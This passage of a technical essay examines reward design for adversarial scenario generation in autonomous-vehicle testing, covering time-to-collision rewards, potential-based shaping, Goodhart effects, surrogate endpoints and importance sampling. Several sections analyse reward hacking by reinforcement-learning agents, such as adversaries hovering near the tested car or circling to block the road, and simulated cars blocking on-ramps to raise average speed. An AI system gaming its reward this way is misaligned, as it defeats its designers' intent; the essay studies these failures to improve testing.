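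With 75 trials per scene, the search raised the average share of scenes with a collision from 14 to 33 percent across four driving systems. On one of these systems, the share was 32 percent with the full reward, 30.6 percent with the summed collision cost alone, and only 13.5 percent with a reward based on the closest distance.

In these scenes, the vehicle under test planned its path once and the simulation ran for only five seconds, so the adversary had little opportunity to gain reward by staying close. In a longer run, a summed reward can encourage the wrong behaviour.

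Suppose the adversary gets a reward of 1/TTC at each step, with ten steps a second, and a collision adds 50 points and ends the run. At a TTC of 1 second, it gets 10 points a second. It cannot hold this TTC for long in a single approach, because the gap shrinks by almost two-thirds every second, but it can drop back and close in again. After a total of 10 seconds at this TTC, it has about 100 points without a collision. If it instead drives straight into the vehicle under test from a TTC of 3 seconds, it gets about 40 points on the way and 50 for the collision, or about 90 in total. The adversary therefore learns to hover near the vehicle.

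In a run of fixed length, the adversary could earn even more reward by staying close to a collision until the last moment and then crashing. But if it has no information about how much time is left, or cannot cause a collision on demand, trying to crash may never increase its expected reward.

*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a reward of this form, with 1/TTC at every step and 100 for a collision, and describes the 100 as "chosen ineptly". A larger bonus prevents hovering only if it exceeds the most the adversary could earn without a collision. In a 60-second run with ten steps a second and a maximum of 2 points per step, the bonus would have to exceed 1,200.

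Adversaries do exploit such rewards. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) rewarded an adversary for speed, for being close to the vehicle under test and for hitting it. When the reward left out three other terms, including a penalty for straying from its path, the adversary learned to block the road by circling at top speed.

Another possible remedy is a time penalty. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) penalizes the adversary by 0.05 to encourage it to cause a collision as soon as possible. In the example above, a penalty of 0.05 per step would make no difference, because hovering earns about 1 per step.

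Some testers want the adversary to pressure the vehicle under test by staying close to it without causing a crash. *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* (2024) describes a car-following test in which the reward is highest when the two vehicles are 25 centimetres apart, falls to zero at 20 metres, and is lowest for a collision.

### Paying for changes in danger

The same problem arose in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the mistake with numbers. The program loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 extra points for a step towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. One step forward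 and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the program can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely than by reaching the goal. If it also loses 3 extra points for each step away, the same pair of steps loses 2 points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the original reward at every step:

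shaping reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards unless it is 1. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this shaping reward never changes which policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal. They also showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

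The theorem holds because the payments cancel. With γ equal to 1, a run through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on to *s*ₙ earns a total shaping reward of

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), and the adversary cannot change it after the start. The terms cancel in the same way when γ is less than 1.

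In the hovering example, let the potential be 1/TTC, or zero when the vehicles are not on a collision course or the run has ended. The adversary earns 0.5 when TTC falls from 2 seconds to 1, loses 0.5 when TTC returns to 2, and earns nothing while TTC stays at 1.

The table compares the three rewards. In each case, the run starts with the vehicles off a collision course, a collision gives a reward of 50, and γ is 1.

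| What the adversary does | Run minimum | Sum of 1/TTC | Change in 1/TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes steadily from a TTC of 3 s to 1 s, then backs off | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Holds TTC near 1 s for a total of 10 s | −1 | 100 | 0 |
| Closes steadily from a TTC of 3 s and collides | 50 | 90 | 50 |

Only the summed reward ranks a run that stays close to a collision above one that ends in a collision. The shaped reward avoids this, but it gives every safe run the same total, so a genetic algorithm that uses only totals would get no more information from it than from a collision-only reward. Shaping helps in reinforcement learning because the adversary receives each reward as it acts and can learn early which actions bring a collision closer.

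How much shaping helps depends on the potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the highest reward the program can expect to earn from each state onwards. For this adversary, that is 50 times its chance of eventually causing a collision if it plays as well as possible. The reciprocal of TTC is a good guide only if it rises and falls with that chance. Shaping also preserves any faults in the original reward, such as giving credit for collisions that nobody could have avoided.

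In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar reward based on distance. The adversary gains reward when it moves towards a point where it could come into conflict with the vehicle under test and loses the same amount when it moves away, so circling earns nothing. It receives a bonus of 15 for coming within 2 metres of that point. The theorem does not fully apply, because the formula does not reset the potential at the end of the run, and an adversary that approaches the point without reaching it keeps the reward it has earned.

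### When TTC is infinite

All these rewards need a finite value even when the road users are not on a collision course and TTC is infinite. The earlier junction example shows what can go wrong. Two cars approach at right angles at 10 metres per second, and the first again starts 20 metres from the crossing point.

Suppose neither car reacts. If the second car starts between 20 and about 26.3 metres away, they collide and minimum TTC is zero. If it starts slightly further back, it passes just behind the first car and TTC is infinite throughout. The score jumps from the best possible value to the worst over a few centimetres. Beyond that point, the score is the same whether the cars miss each other by a tenth of a second or by ten seconds, so minimum TTC gives the search no more guidance than a collision-only reward. If the vehicle under test brakes for a predicted collision, intermediate values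 appear, but all scenarios without a predicted collision still score the same.

Jumps in the reward can mislead search methods that estimate a slope from neighbouring scenarios. Wang and colleagues used a score that did not vary smoothly, and two such methods reached collision rates of only 15 and 19 percent, while Bayesian optimisation reached 28.5 percent with fewer trials.

The simplest fix is to cap TTC, for example by replacing every value above 10 seconds with 10. The program can then calculate averages and compare runs, but the flat region remains.

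Using 1/TTC makes the reward zero when TTC is infinite, but the reward then grows without limit as TTC approaches zero. At a TTC of 0.01 seconds, the reward for a single step is 100, twice the collision bonus in the hovering example. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) uses a reward for short time headways that has the same problem, and caps the reward at 100.

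*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* computes TTC as distance divided by the absolute value of the relative speed. This gives a finite TTC even to vehicles moving apart, but it also lets the adversary earn as much reward by driving away from the vehicle under test as by driving towards it.

Many testers add a distance term, which keeps changing when TTC does not. In the junction example, the cars come closer together if the second starts 30 metres away than if it starts 40 metres away, so the distance term can guide the search. Post-encroachment time (PET) also differs between the two cases, at about 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, provided both cars pass through the junction.

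But vehicles can be close together without being in danger. In *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to cut in front of the vehicle under test. Its reward was a distance-based risk score at each step of a tenth of a second, plus a bonus of 200 for a collision. The printed formula has its signs reversed, but the text makes clear that getting closer should increase the reward. With their settings, an adversary driving alongside in the next lane earns almost 18 points per step, which is nearly the maximum. In little more than a second, it would earn as much as the collision bonus. This incentive to stay alongside comes from the distance term, not from TTC.

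### A complete objective: on-demand scenario generation

A tester may want dangerous scenarios on one occasion and ordinary ones on another. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, built a generator with a dial for this, called ω, which runs from 0 to 1. They measure the danger of a run as

danger = number of collisions × collision coefficient − minimum TTC

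They measure naturalness with a statistical model trained on recorded traffic, which estimates how likely a combination of scenario parameters is in real driving. After rescaling both values to lie between 0 and 1, the program searches for scenarios that maximise

(danger^(ω²) + naturalness^((1 − ω)²))^(e^(ω(1 − ω)))

When ω is 1, the naturalness term is always 1, so only danger affects the ranking, and when ω is 0, only naturalness affects it. For values in between, the program trades one off against the other. For example, a scenario with a danger of 0.9 and a naturalness of 0.1 ranks below one with 0.5 for both when ω is 0.5, but above it when ω is 0.7. Yan and colleagues describe the outer exponent as amplifying the effect of ω, but it can't change the ranking of scenarios within a search, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in order.

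The search uses a particle swarm, in which each scenario moves towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best scenario in its group of similar scenarios. Keeping the groups separate helps the program find several kinds of danger instead of many copies of one.

Because the objective uses minimum TTC, staying close for longer earns no extra reward. Yan and colleagues do not report the collision coefficient or explain how they treat an infinite TTC. The second omission matters because three of their six scenario types take place at urban junctions without traffic lights, where TTC is often infinite. The other three involve a car ahead braking and two kinds of highway cut-in, one with an extra vehicle behind.

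They tested five driving systems, including Apollo, an industrial system from the Chinese company Baidu. They compared their generator with BehAVExplor, a 2023 program that searches for varied behaviour by the vehicle under test. Each method generated 1,000 scenarios for every combination of driving system and scenario type, and they repeated this ten times. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that ended in an accident.

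| Method | All five systems | Apollo, all scenario types | Apollo, simple cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehAVExplor | 14.1 | 8.2 | 23.1 |
| On-demand generator, ω = 0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| ω = 0.3 | 24.0 | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| ω = 0.5 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 9.0 |
| ω = 0.7 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 13.3 |
| ω = 1 | 41.7 | 37.9 | 15.1 |

The accident rate rises with ω, as intended. The generator's rate averages 27.2 percent over all five settings, almost twice that of BehAVExplor. Yan and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that settings above 0.5 gave higher rates for every system and scenario. For Apollo in the simple cut-in, BehAVExplor had a higher rate than the generator at every setting. At ω = 0.7, it also had a slightly higher rate for two other systems in that scenario.

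The two programs differ in both their search methods and their objectives, so the comparison does not show how much minimum TTC contributed. Yan and colleagues did not test the generator with a different measure of danger.

A higher accident rate also did not mean a wider range of accidents. In a separate experiment with Apollo, the researchers sorted collisions into 18 types by the vehicles' positions and relative speed. The generator found 15 types at both ω = 0 and ω = 1, although Apollo's accident rate was more than nine times as high at the more dangerous setting. Some of the most dangerous scenarios were of little use for testing. In one highway test, a car in the blind spot of the vehicle under test abruptly changed lanes and hit it, leaving it no time to react. In a more informative, medium-risk scenario, a car edged slightly into the lane and stopped, and a driving system called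 Interfuser, which should have moved over a little, drove into it.

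## Why predicting crashes and steering a search are different tasks

Testers who reward low time-to-collision (TTC) can point out that traffic engineers have compared the measure with real crashes. Getting from those comparisons to a good reward takes five premises:

1. Sites with more low-TTC encounters have more crashes.
2. Of two single scenarios, the one with the lower TTC is therefore the more dangerous.
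3. This still holds in the extreme scenarios that a search reaches.
4. It still holds when an adversary produces the low values on purpose.
5. More crashes are what the tester wants.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, and in Johnsson's data the correlation disappeared at the strictest thresholds. Even a perfect correlation across sites would not prove the other four premises.

### Site totals and single scenarios

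Suppose a city has four junctions with two kinds of low-TTC encounter. In a controlled pass, a driver who has seen the other car passes it with a minimum TTC of 1 second, and one pass in a million ends in a crash. In a late reaction, a driver looks up late and brakes, which usually keeps the TTC at or above 1.8 seconds, but one such encounter in a thousand ends in a crash.

| Junction | Controlled passes per year | Late reactions per year | All encounters below 2 s | Expected crashes per year |
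|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| B | 18,000 | 2,200 | 20,200 | 2.2 |
| C | 27,000 | 2,900 | 29,900 | 2.9 |
| D | 36,000 | 4,100 | 40,100 | 4.1 |

The number of encounters below 2 seconds has a correlation of more than 0.99 with expected crashes, so an engineer could use it to pick the junction that most needs repair. But a search that compares one encounter of each kind will rank the controlled pass higher, even though it is a thousand times less likely to end in a crash. A stricter threshold of 1.5 seconds does not help. The engineer would then count almost only controlled passes, which cause about 1 percent of the crashes, and the correlation would still exceed 0.99 because both kinds of encounter rise with traffic.

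Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use a quick measurement, such as whether a tumour shrinks, in place of a slow outcome, such as survival. They call the quick measurement a surrogate endpoint. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, measure a surrogate's quality in two ways. Trial-level surrogacy is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome, across many trials. Individual-level surrogacy is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. Comparisons of junctions resemble the trial-level measure, but a search needs something like the individual-level one.

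The tests of evasive acceleration and of the learned risk score examined single encounters, comparing the moments before crashes with ordinary driving, so they are more relevant to a search than any correlation between sites. Later in a search, the reward has a harder task, because it must rank candidates that are all close to a collision. TTC would separate both kinds of encounter in the table from ordinary traffic but rank the two in the wrong order.

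### What happens at the extremes

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

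Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and affects every imperfect proxy. If a score equals true danger plus random error, the highest-scoring scenarios combine real danger with a large positive error. They are therefore less dangerous than their scores suggest, though still more dangerous than average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to a region where the earlier relationship between a measure and the goal no longer holds. One cause is a simplified model that fits ordinary cases well enough but not extreme ones. Another is a change of regime, in which a different process produces the extreme values.

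The relationship between minimum TTC and required braking changes at low speeds. When cars approach a queue at the same high speed, a lower TTC always means harder braking. But a search that can also vary the speed may find very slow cars that need only gentle braking despite a very low TTC, like the parking car in the earlier examples.

Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019) make a similar point about distance in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*. The scenario with the smallest gap does not necessarily violate a safety rule, because slow vehicles can safely drive closer together. They propose scoring each run by the smallest value of the actual gap minus the safe distance, as Ramezani and colleagues also did, so that a negative score always indicates a violation. This corrects for speed if the safe-distance formula, such as the one in RSS, is right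 for the scenarios the search reaches.

The harm from selecting scenarios by a proxy score depends on how the proxy fails. Suppose the score is normally distributed in everyday traffic and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true danger of individual scenarios, which is a generous assumption. A search then keeps only the highest-scoring scenarios. The table gives the averages for these scenarios, in standard deviations above the everyday average.

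| Share of everyday scenarios kept | Average score | Average danger if the relationship stays linear | Lowest average danger compatible with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A tenth | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| A hundredth | 2.7 | 2.1 | −3.6 |
| A thousandth | 3.4 | 2.7 | −16 |

In the third column, which shows regressional Goodhart alone, danger lags behind the score but keeps rising. If the errors are also normally distributed, the correlation between score and danger is only about 0.33 among the top-scoring thousandth of scenarios, but those scenarios are still far more dangerous than average.

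Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. They sort the possible results of pushing a proxy ever higher into four cases:

| Case | What happens as the proxy rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
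| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

They prove that the benign case applies when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. So a poor correlation with danger among the scenarios a search has selected is not enough reason to reject a reward.

The outcome changes when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from great danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is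 low, so selecting for the proxy drives the goal towards zero. The equivalent for TTC would be many harmless scenarios with extreme values, such as creeping cars and controlled passes. The speeds and manoeuvres the tester allows determine whether a search finds many of them.

The last column of the table comes from work on reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is an *r*-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

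Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of the optimised policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter one. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

true gain ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. Each situation has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's situations, minus 1. If a search keeps a tenth of everyday scenarios, each of them becomes ten times as common, so χ² is 9. If it keeps a hundredth, χ² is 99.

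The bound weakens quickly because rare scenarios contribute little to a correlation. If the top 1 percent of scenarios were all harmless, the other 99 percent could still produce a correlation of 0.8. The correlation gives no information about situations that never occur under the base policy, such as cut-ins that a search generates but nobody has recorded. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward in such situations could be arbitrarily bad.

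These are worst cases, and real proxies may do much better. But Laidlaw and colleagues also show a severe failure in a traffic simulation. A few automated cars were meant to keep everyone's total travel time low, but were rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Under ordinary human-like driving, higher average speed went with lower travel time. When a program optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Measured by travel time, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

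Laidlaw and colleagues prevented this by penalising behaviour that departed from the base policy, and travel times were then better than with ordinary driving. Testers do something similar when they reward natural behaviour, as the on-demand generator does at low settings of its dial. However, favouring natural behaviour works against the purpose of the search, because the failures developers have not yet seen are likely to be in unusual scenarios.

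A tester also cannot expect to find a measure that is safe to optimise without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It finds that proxies are almost never unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' summary of the result, an unhackable proxy would have to be the true reward on a different scale.

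### Low values produced on purpose

In ordinary traffic, a low TTC and a crash often have the same cause. For example, a driver who is looking at a phone gets too close to the car ahead and is also slow to brake. The low TTC is then a sign of the inattention that makes a crash likely. An adversary in a simulator can produce an equally low TTC by steering towards the vehicle under test, but this doesn't impair the vehicle's cameras or software, so the low TTC is not a sign that the vehicle will be slow to react.

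Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as causal Goodhart, in which an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In the purest case, which they call metric manipulation, someone changes only the proxy, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. A simulated car that aims at the vehicle under test but always turns away in time comes close to this.

A heart trial called CAST illustrates the difference between observing a surrogate and intervening on it. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that researchers gave 755 such patients either encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo. Berger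 (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, cites the trial as proof that correcting an irregular heartbeat need not prolong life.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for such surrogates. Molenberghs and colleagues list its four criteria: the treatment affects the surrogate, the treatment affects the true outcome, the surrogate is related to the true outcome, and the surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on that outcome. Berger shows that this test is not enough, because although any treatment that affects the true outcome must also affect a surrogate that passes, a treatment can affect such a surrogate without affecting the true outcome.

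In a search, the adversary's manoeuvre is the treatment, minimum TTC is the surrogate, and a crash is the outcome. TTC would capture the manoeuvre's full effect only if the chance of a crash depended solely on how low TTC fell, not on how the adversary lowered it. The parking car and the car approaching a queue show that this condition fails, because they have the same TTC but different chances of a crash.

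Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that responds to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant name one version the cobra effect, after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A genetic algorithm that chooses starting positions and speeds mostly selects scenarios, so its main risks are regressional and extremal Goodhart. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning acts throughout the run and can find behaviour the tester never considered, such as hovering near the vehicle under test to collect reward.

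### Why a perfect crash predictor would still reward ramming

Suppose a measure avoided all these problems and gave the exact probability that any scenario would end in a crash. If the adversary drives at full speed into the back of the vehicle under test while it waits at a red light, the probability is 1. If a car ahead brakes from a safe distance and a software fault makes the vehicle under test brake too late in three runs out of ten, the probability is 0.3. A search that maximises this measure will choose the first scenario over the second, even though the second exposes a fault in the vehicle's software.

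The fault lies in the goal, so no further validation against crash records could correct it. An engineer who judges a junction wants to count both crashes, because people get hurt in both. A tester wants to know where the vehicle does worse than it should, which is closer to

avoidable risk = P(crash with the vehicle under test) − P(crash with a competent driver)

The avoidable risk of the ramming is 1 − 1 = 0. If a competent driver would crash behind the braking car in one run out of a hundred, the avoidable risk of the braking scenario is 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29, so it now ranks above the ramming.

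In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error false rejection. The vehicle fails a test that no software could have passed with its brakes and steering, and the tester wrongly blames the software. They find that most methods for generating critical tests do not account for what the vehicle can physically do. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, likewise found that most studies recorded a failure without considering whether the vehicle could have avoided it. One of the reviewed studies counted every collision, including some that were the pedestrian's fault.

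In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) tested several methods on a simulated highway, including PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches for low TTC and short distances. They classified only about 31 percent of PAFOT's collisions as avoidable. They suspect that in some runs PAFOT placed a car right beside the vehicle under test, which led to a series of almost immediate collisions.

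They acknowledge that their rule for avoidability is rough. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop, assuming it could brake at 6.5 metres per second squared. If another car rams the vehicle from behind on an empty road, the rule counts the collision as avoidable, although braking would only make the impact worse. The rule also misses collisions that the vehicle could have prevented by slowing down three seconds before impact. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 31 percent.

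Testers can make the reward depend on which vehicle caused the collision. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), a collision that the vehicle under test causes earns 1.0, and any other collision earns 0. A run without a collision earns between 0.40 and 0.85 if TTC becomes low and at most 0.3 if the vehicles only come close, so a near miss earns more than ramming the vehicle under test. Scenarios in which the two vehicles collide almost immediately are invalid and lose 1 point.

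Such a reward describes the tester's goal much better, but it still depends on TTC to guide the search until the first collision of the right kind. If TTC ranks the safe runs badly, the search may focus on near misses that could only turn into collisions that earn no reward. *FREA* (2024) instead trains the adversary under the constraint that the vehicle under test must still be able to escape. In its experiments, *FREA* produced the least severe collisions, while two methods without the constraint caused many severe ones.

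### The simulator checks every collision

Defenders of TTC as a reward can accept most of these objections and still argue that they matter little. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification, the task of finding failures, as finding a disturbance *x*, such as the adversary's movements, for which the simulated run *f*(*x*) violates a stated safety property. This definition does not include the reward. The reward only guides the search, and the simulator then determines whether the vehicle collided.

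A bad reward therefore cannot make the search report a collision that did not happen in the simulation. If the vehicle under test drives into a car that braked a safe distance ahead, developers can replay the run, find the fault and fix it, whether the search found the collision using TTC, using a worse measure or by luck. They can also discard unavoidable collisions. None of this requires comparing TTC with crash records.

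Even a crude reward can speed up the search. If one random scenario in 10,000 reveals a fault, a reward that raises this to one in 100 saves 99 percent of the simulation time. Under the benign form of Goodhart's law, such a reward can keep working when its correlation with danger has almost disappeared. A tester can also limit the harm from a misleading reward by choosing every second scenario at random. The search then needs, at worst, about twice as many runs to find its first fault as random testing alone.

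This is a strong defence of the failures a search finds, to the extent that the simulator is realistic. It does not cover conclusions testers draw from failures the search does not find, or from runs that end without a collision.

A reward can steer a search away from some faults as well as towards others. If a search is rewarded for low TTC, it gains no reward for finding that a vehicle follows too closely at equal speed, because TTC is then infinite. If the reward considers only other vehicles, the search also gains nothing for finding that the vehicle drifts into barriers. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. Developers who fix that failure may believe they have dealt with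 the vehicle's main weakness.

Relying on a conflict measure is riskiest when the search finds no failures, because a measure good enough to find some faults may be far from good enough to show that there are none. Hauer and colleagues describe an ideal in which the search finds the worst scenario of a given type, and the tester considers the vehicle safe if it handles that scenario. This conclusion holds only if the reward ranks scenarios correctly, including the extreme ones, and the search reaches the worst of them.

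Random testing lets a tester estimate an upper limit on a vehicle's failure rate. If a vehicle failed in 1 percent of everyday scenarios, 300 of them drawn at random would all end safely only about 5 percent of the time. After 300 safe runs, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Ten thousand safe runs from a guided search can't be used this way, because the search did not draw them at random and they may all come from a region where the reward was flat.

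Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a driving system rational if surviving the most dangerous scenarios means it can also handle milder ones. They tested eight openly available systems for this property and for a related kind of consistency, and most lacked them. For example, a system may stop for a car that pulls out right in front of it but try to squeeze past one that pulls out further away. Passing a hard test therefore provides little assurance about easier ones, even if the reward correctly distinguishes the hard tests from the easier ones.

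The defence also fails when testers count low TTC itself as a failure. Li, Sifakis and colleagues stress the difference between an observed violation and a risk inferred from a surrogate measure. When a benchmark such as *AgentDrive* classifies a run as unsafe because minimum TTC fell below 0.5 seconds, there is no collision for the simulator to confirm. Even a parking car's TTC could fall below that threshold. If a search looks for such runs, TTC both guides the search and determines whether it has succeeded, so all the errors in the measure directly affect the results.

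### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Corso and colleagues separate falsification from two other tasks. One is to find the most likely failure, which means the violation with the highest probability in real traffic. The other is to estimate the overall probability of failure:

*P*(failure) = the probability that *f*(*x*) violates the safety property when *x* comes from real traffic

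This probability is closest to what a traffic engineer wants to know about a junction, and regulators and the public probably care about it most. The share of collisions in a guided search cannot replace it. The on-demand generator caused accidents in 41.7 percent of its most dangerous scenarios, but that figure depended on the generator's choice of scenarios as much as on the driving systems.

A method called importance sampling can get from one to the other. The tester deliberately runs too many dangerous scenarios, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a scenario in real traffic, *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, and there are *N* runs, then

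estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that failed

Suppose one cut-in in a thousand leaves a very short gap. A tester runs 1,000 cut-ins, half of them with short gaps. The vehicle crashes in 50 of the short-gap runs and in none of the others, a raw crash rate of 5 percent. But short gaps are 500 times as common in the test as on the road, so the tester weights each crash by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated rate on the road is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one crash in 10,000 cut-ins, which is 1/500 of the raw rate.

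Here, the surrogate measure helps choose *q*. A good measure makes the estimate more precise by concentrating the test on scenarios where the vehicle is likely to fail. A poor one reduces precision but, in principle, does not bias the estimate, so the defence that the simulator checks every collision also applies to estimating rates.

It applies only if the test gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, and even then the estimate can be very sensitive to a single crash. In the example, one crash among the 500 ordinary cut-ins would have had a weight of about 2 and added 0.002 to the estimate, making it 21 times as high. With no crashes in those 500 runs, the tester still cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6 percent in ordinary cut-ins, which is 60 times the estimate for all cut-ins. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the scenarios that the surrogate measure rated as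 harmless.

An ordinary search has an even bigger problem, because it repeatedly moves towards higher rewards and may stop visiting whole regions, leaving some failures no chance of appearing. The tester often cannot calculate *q* either. The weights also require *p*, the frequency of each scenario in real traffic. Testers can get *p* from recordings for common cut-ins, but recordings contain few of the rare ones that a search is designed to find.

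## Whether evidence from human drivers applies to automated vehicles

A tester who knows how often each scenario occurs on real roads still needs to know how likely a low time-to-collision (TTC) is to lead to a crash when software is driving. The crash-to-conflict ratios described earlier all come from human drivers. In the causal model of Davis and colleagues, the ratio depends on how often a driver's evasive action is too weak for the situation, and that rate will differ between drivers. The mix of situations may also change, because an automated vehicle may keep a different distance from other road users than a human driver would, and people may treat it differently from an ordinary car.

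### One TTC, three outcomes

In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away, with a TTC of 2 seconds. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking and hits the queue at 15.5 metres per second. An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds covers 6 metres before braking and stops 9 metres short of the queue. A system that never detects the queue hits it at 20 metres per second.

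The shortest TTC from which a driver can still stop in time is

shortest safe TTC = reaction time + closing speed / (2 × braking deceleration)

| Who is driving | Reaction time | Result at a TTC of 2 s | Shortest safe TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.5 s | Crash at 15.5 m/s | 2.75 s |
| System that detects the queue | 0.3 s | Stops 9 m short | 1.55 s |
| System that does not detect the queue | Never reacts | Crash at 20 m/s | None |

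A threshold of 2 seconds would therefore pick out situations that a working system can handle but this person cannot escape by braking. Westhofen and colleagues warn that a suitable TTC limit can depend on whether a person or an automated vehicle is driving, and that human reaction times may be the wrong basis for predicting what an automated vehicle will do. Wu and colleagues add that conventional measures ignore the uncertainty in how an automated vehicle plans its path.

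A fast reaction helps less if the software brakes gently. If the system in the example limited its braking to 5 metres per second squared, perhaps to protect passengers or avoid being hit from behind, its shortest safe TTC would rise to 2.3 seconds and it would hit the queue too.

Reaction time also affects how closely a vehicle can follow another. If two cars travelling at 30 metres per second can brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap equal to its speed times its reaction time, which is 45 metres for the human driver and 9 metres for the automated system. A traffic engineer would call the 9-metre gap tailgating. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can allow for the difference because response time is one of its inputs, but a fixed limit on time headway cannot. Developers may still choose the longer gap, in which case the vehicle will have fewer conflicts and a smaller share of them will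 come from following too closely.

### When no evasive action begins

A queue of traffic that the system fails to detect is the hardest case for any conflict measure. Suppose a system misses one obstacle in 100,000, however far away the obstacle first appears, and handles all the others safely. If it meets a million obstacles at an initial TTC of 4 seconds and 10,000 at 2 seconds, the expected number of crashes is 10 at 4 seconds and 0.1 at 2 seconds. An engineer who counted only the 2-second encounters would miss 99 percent of the expected crashes.

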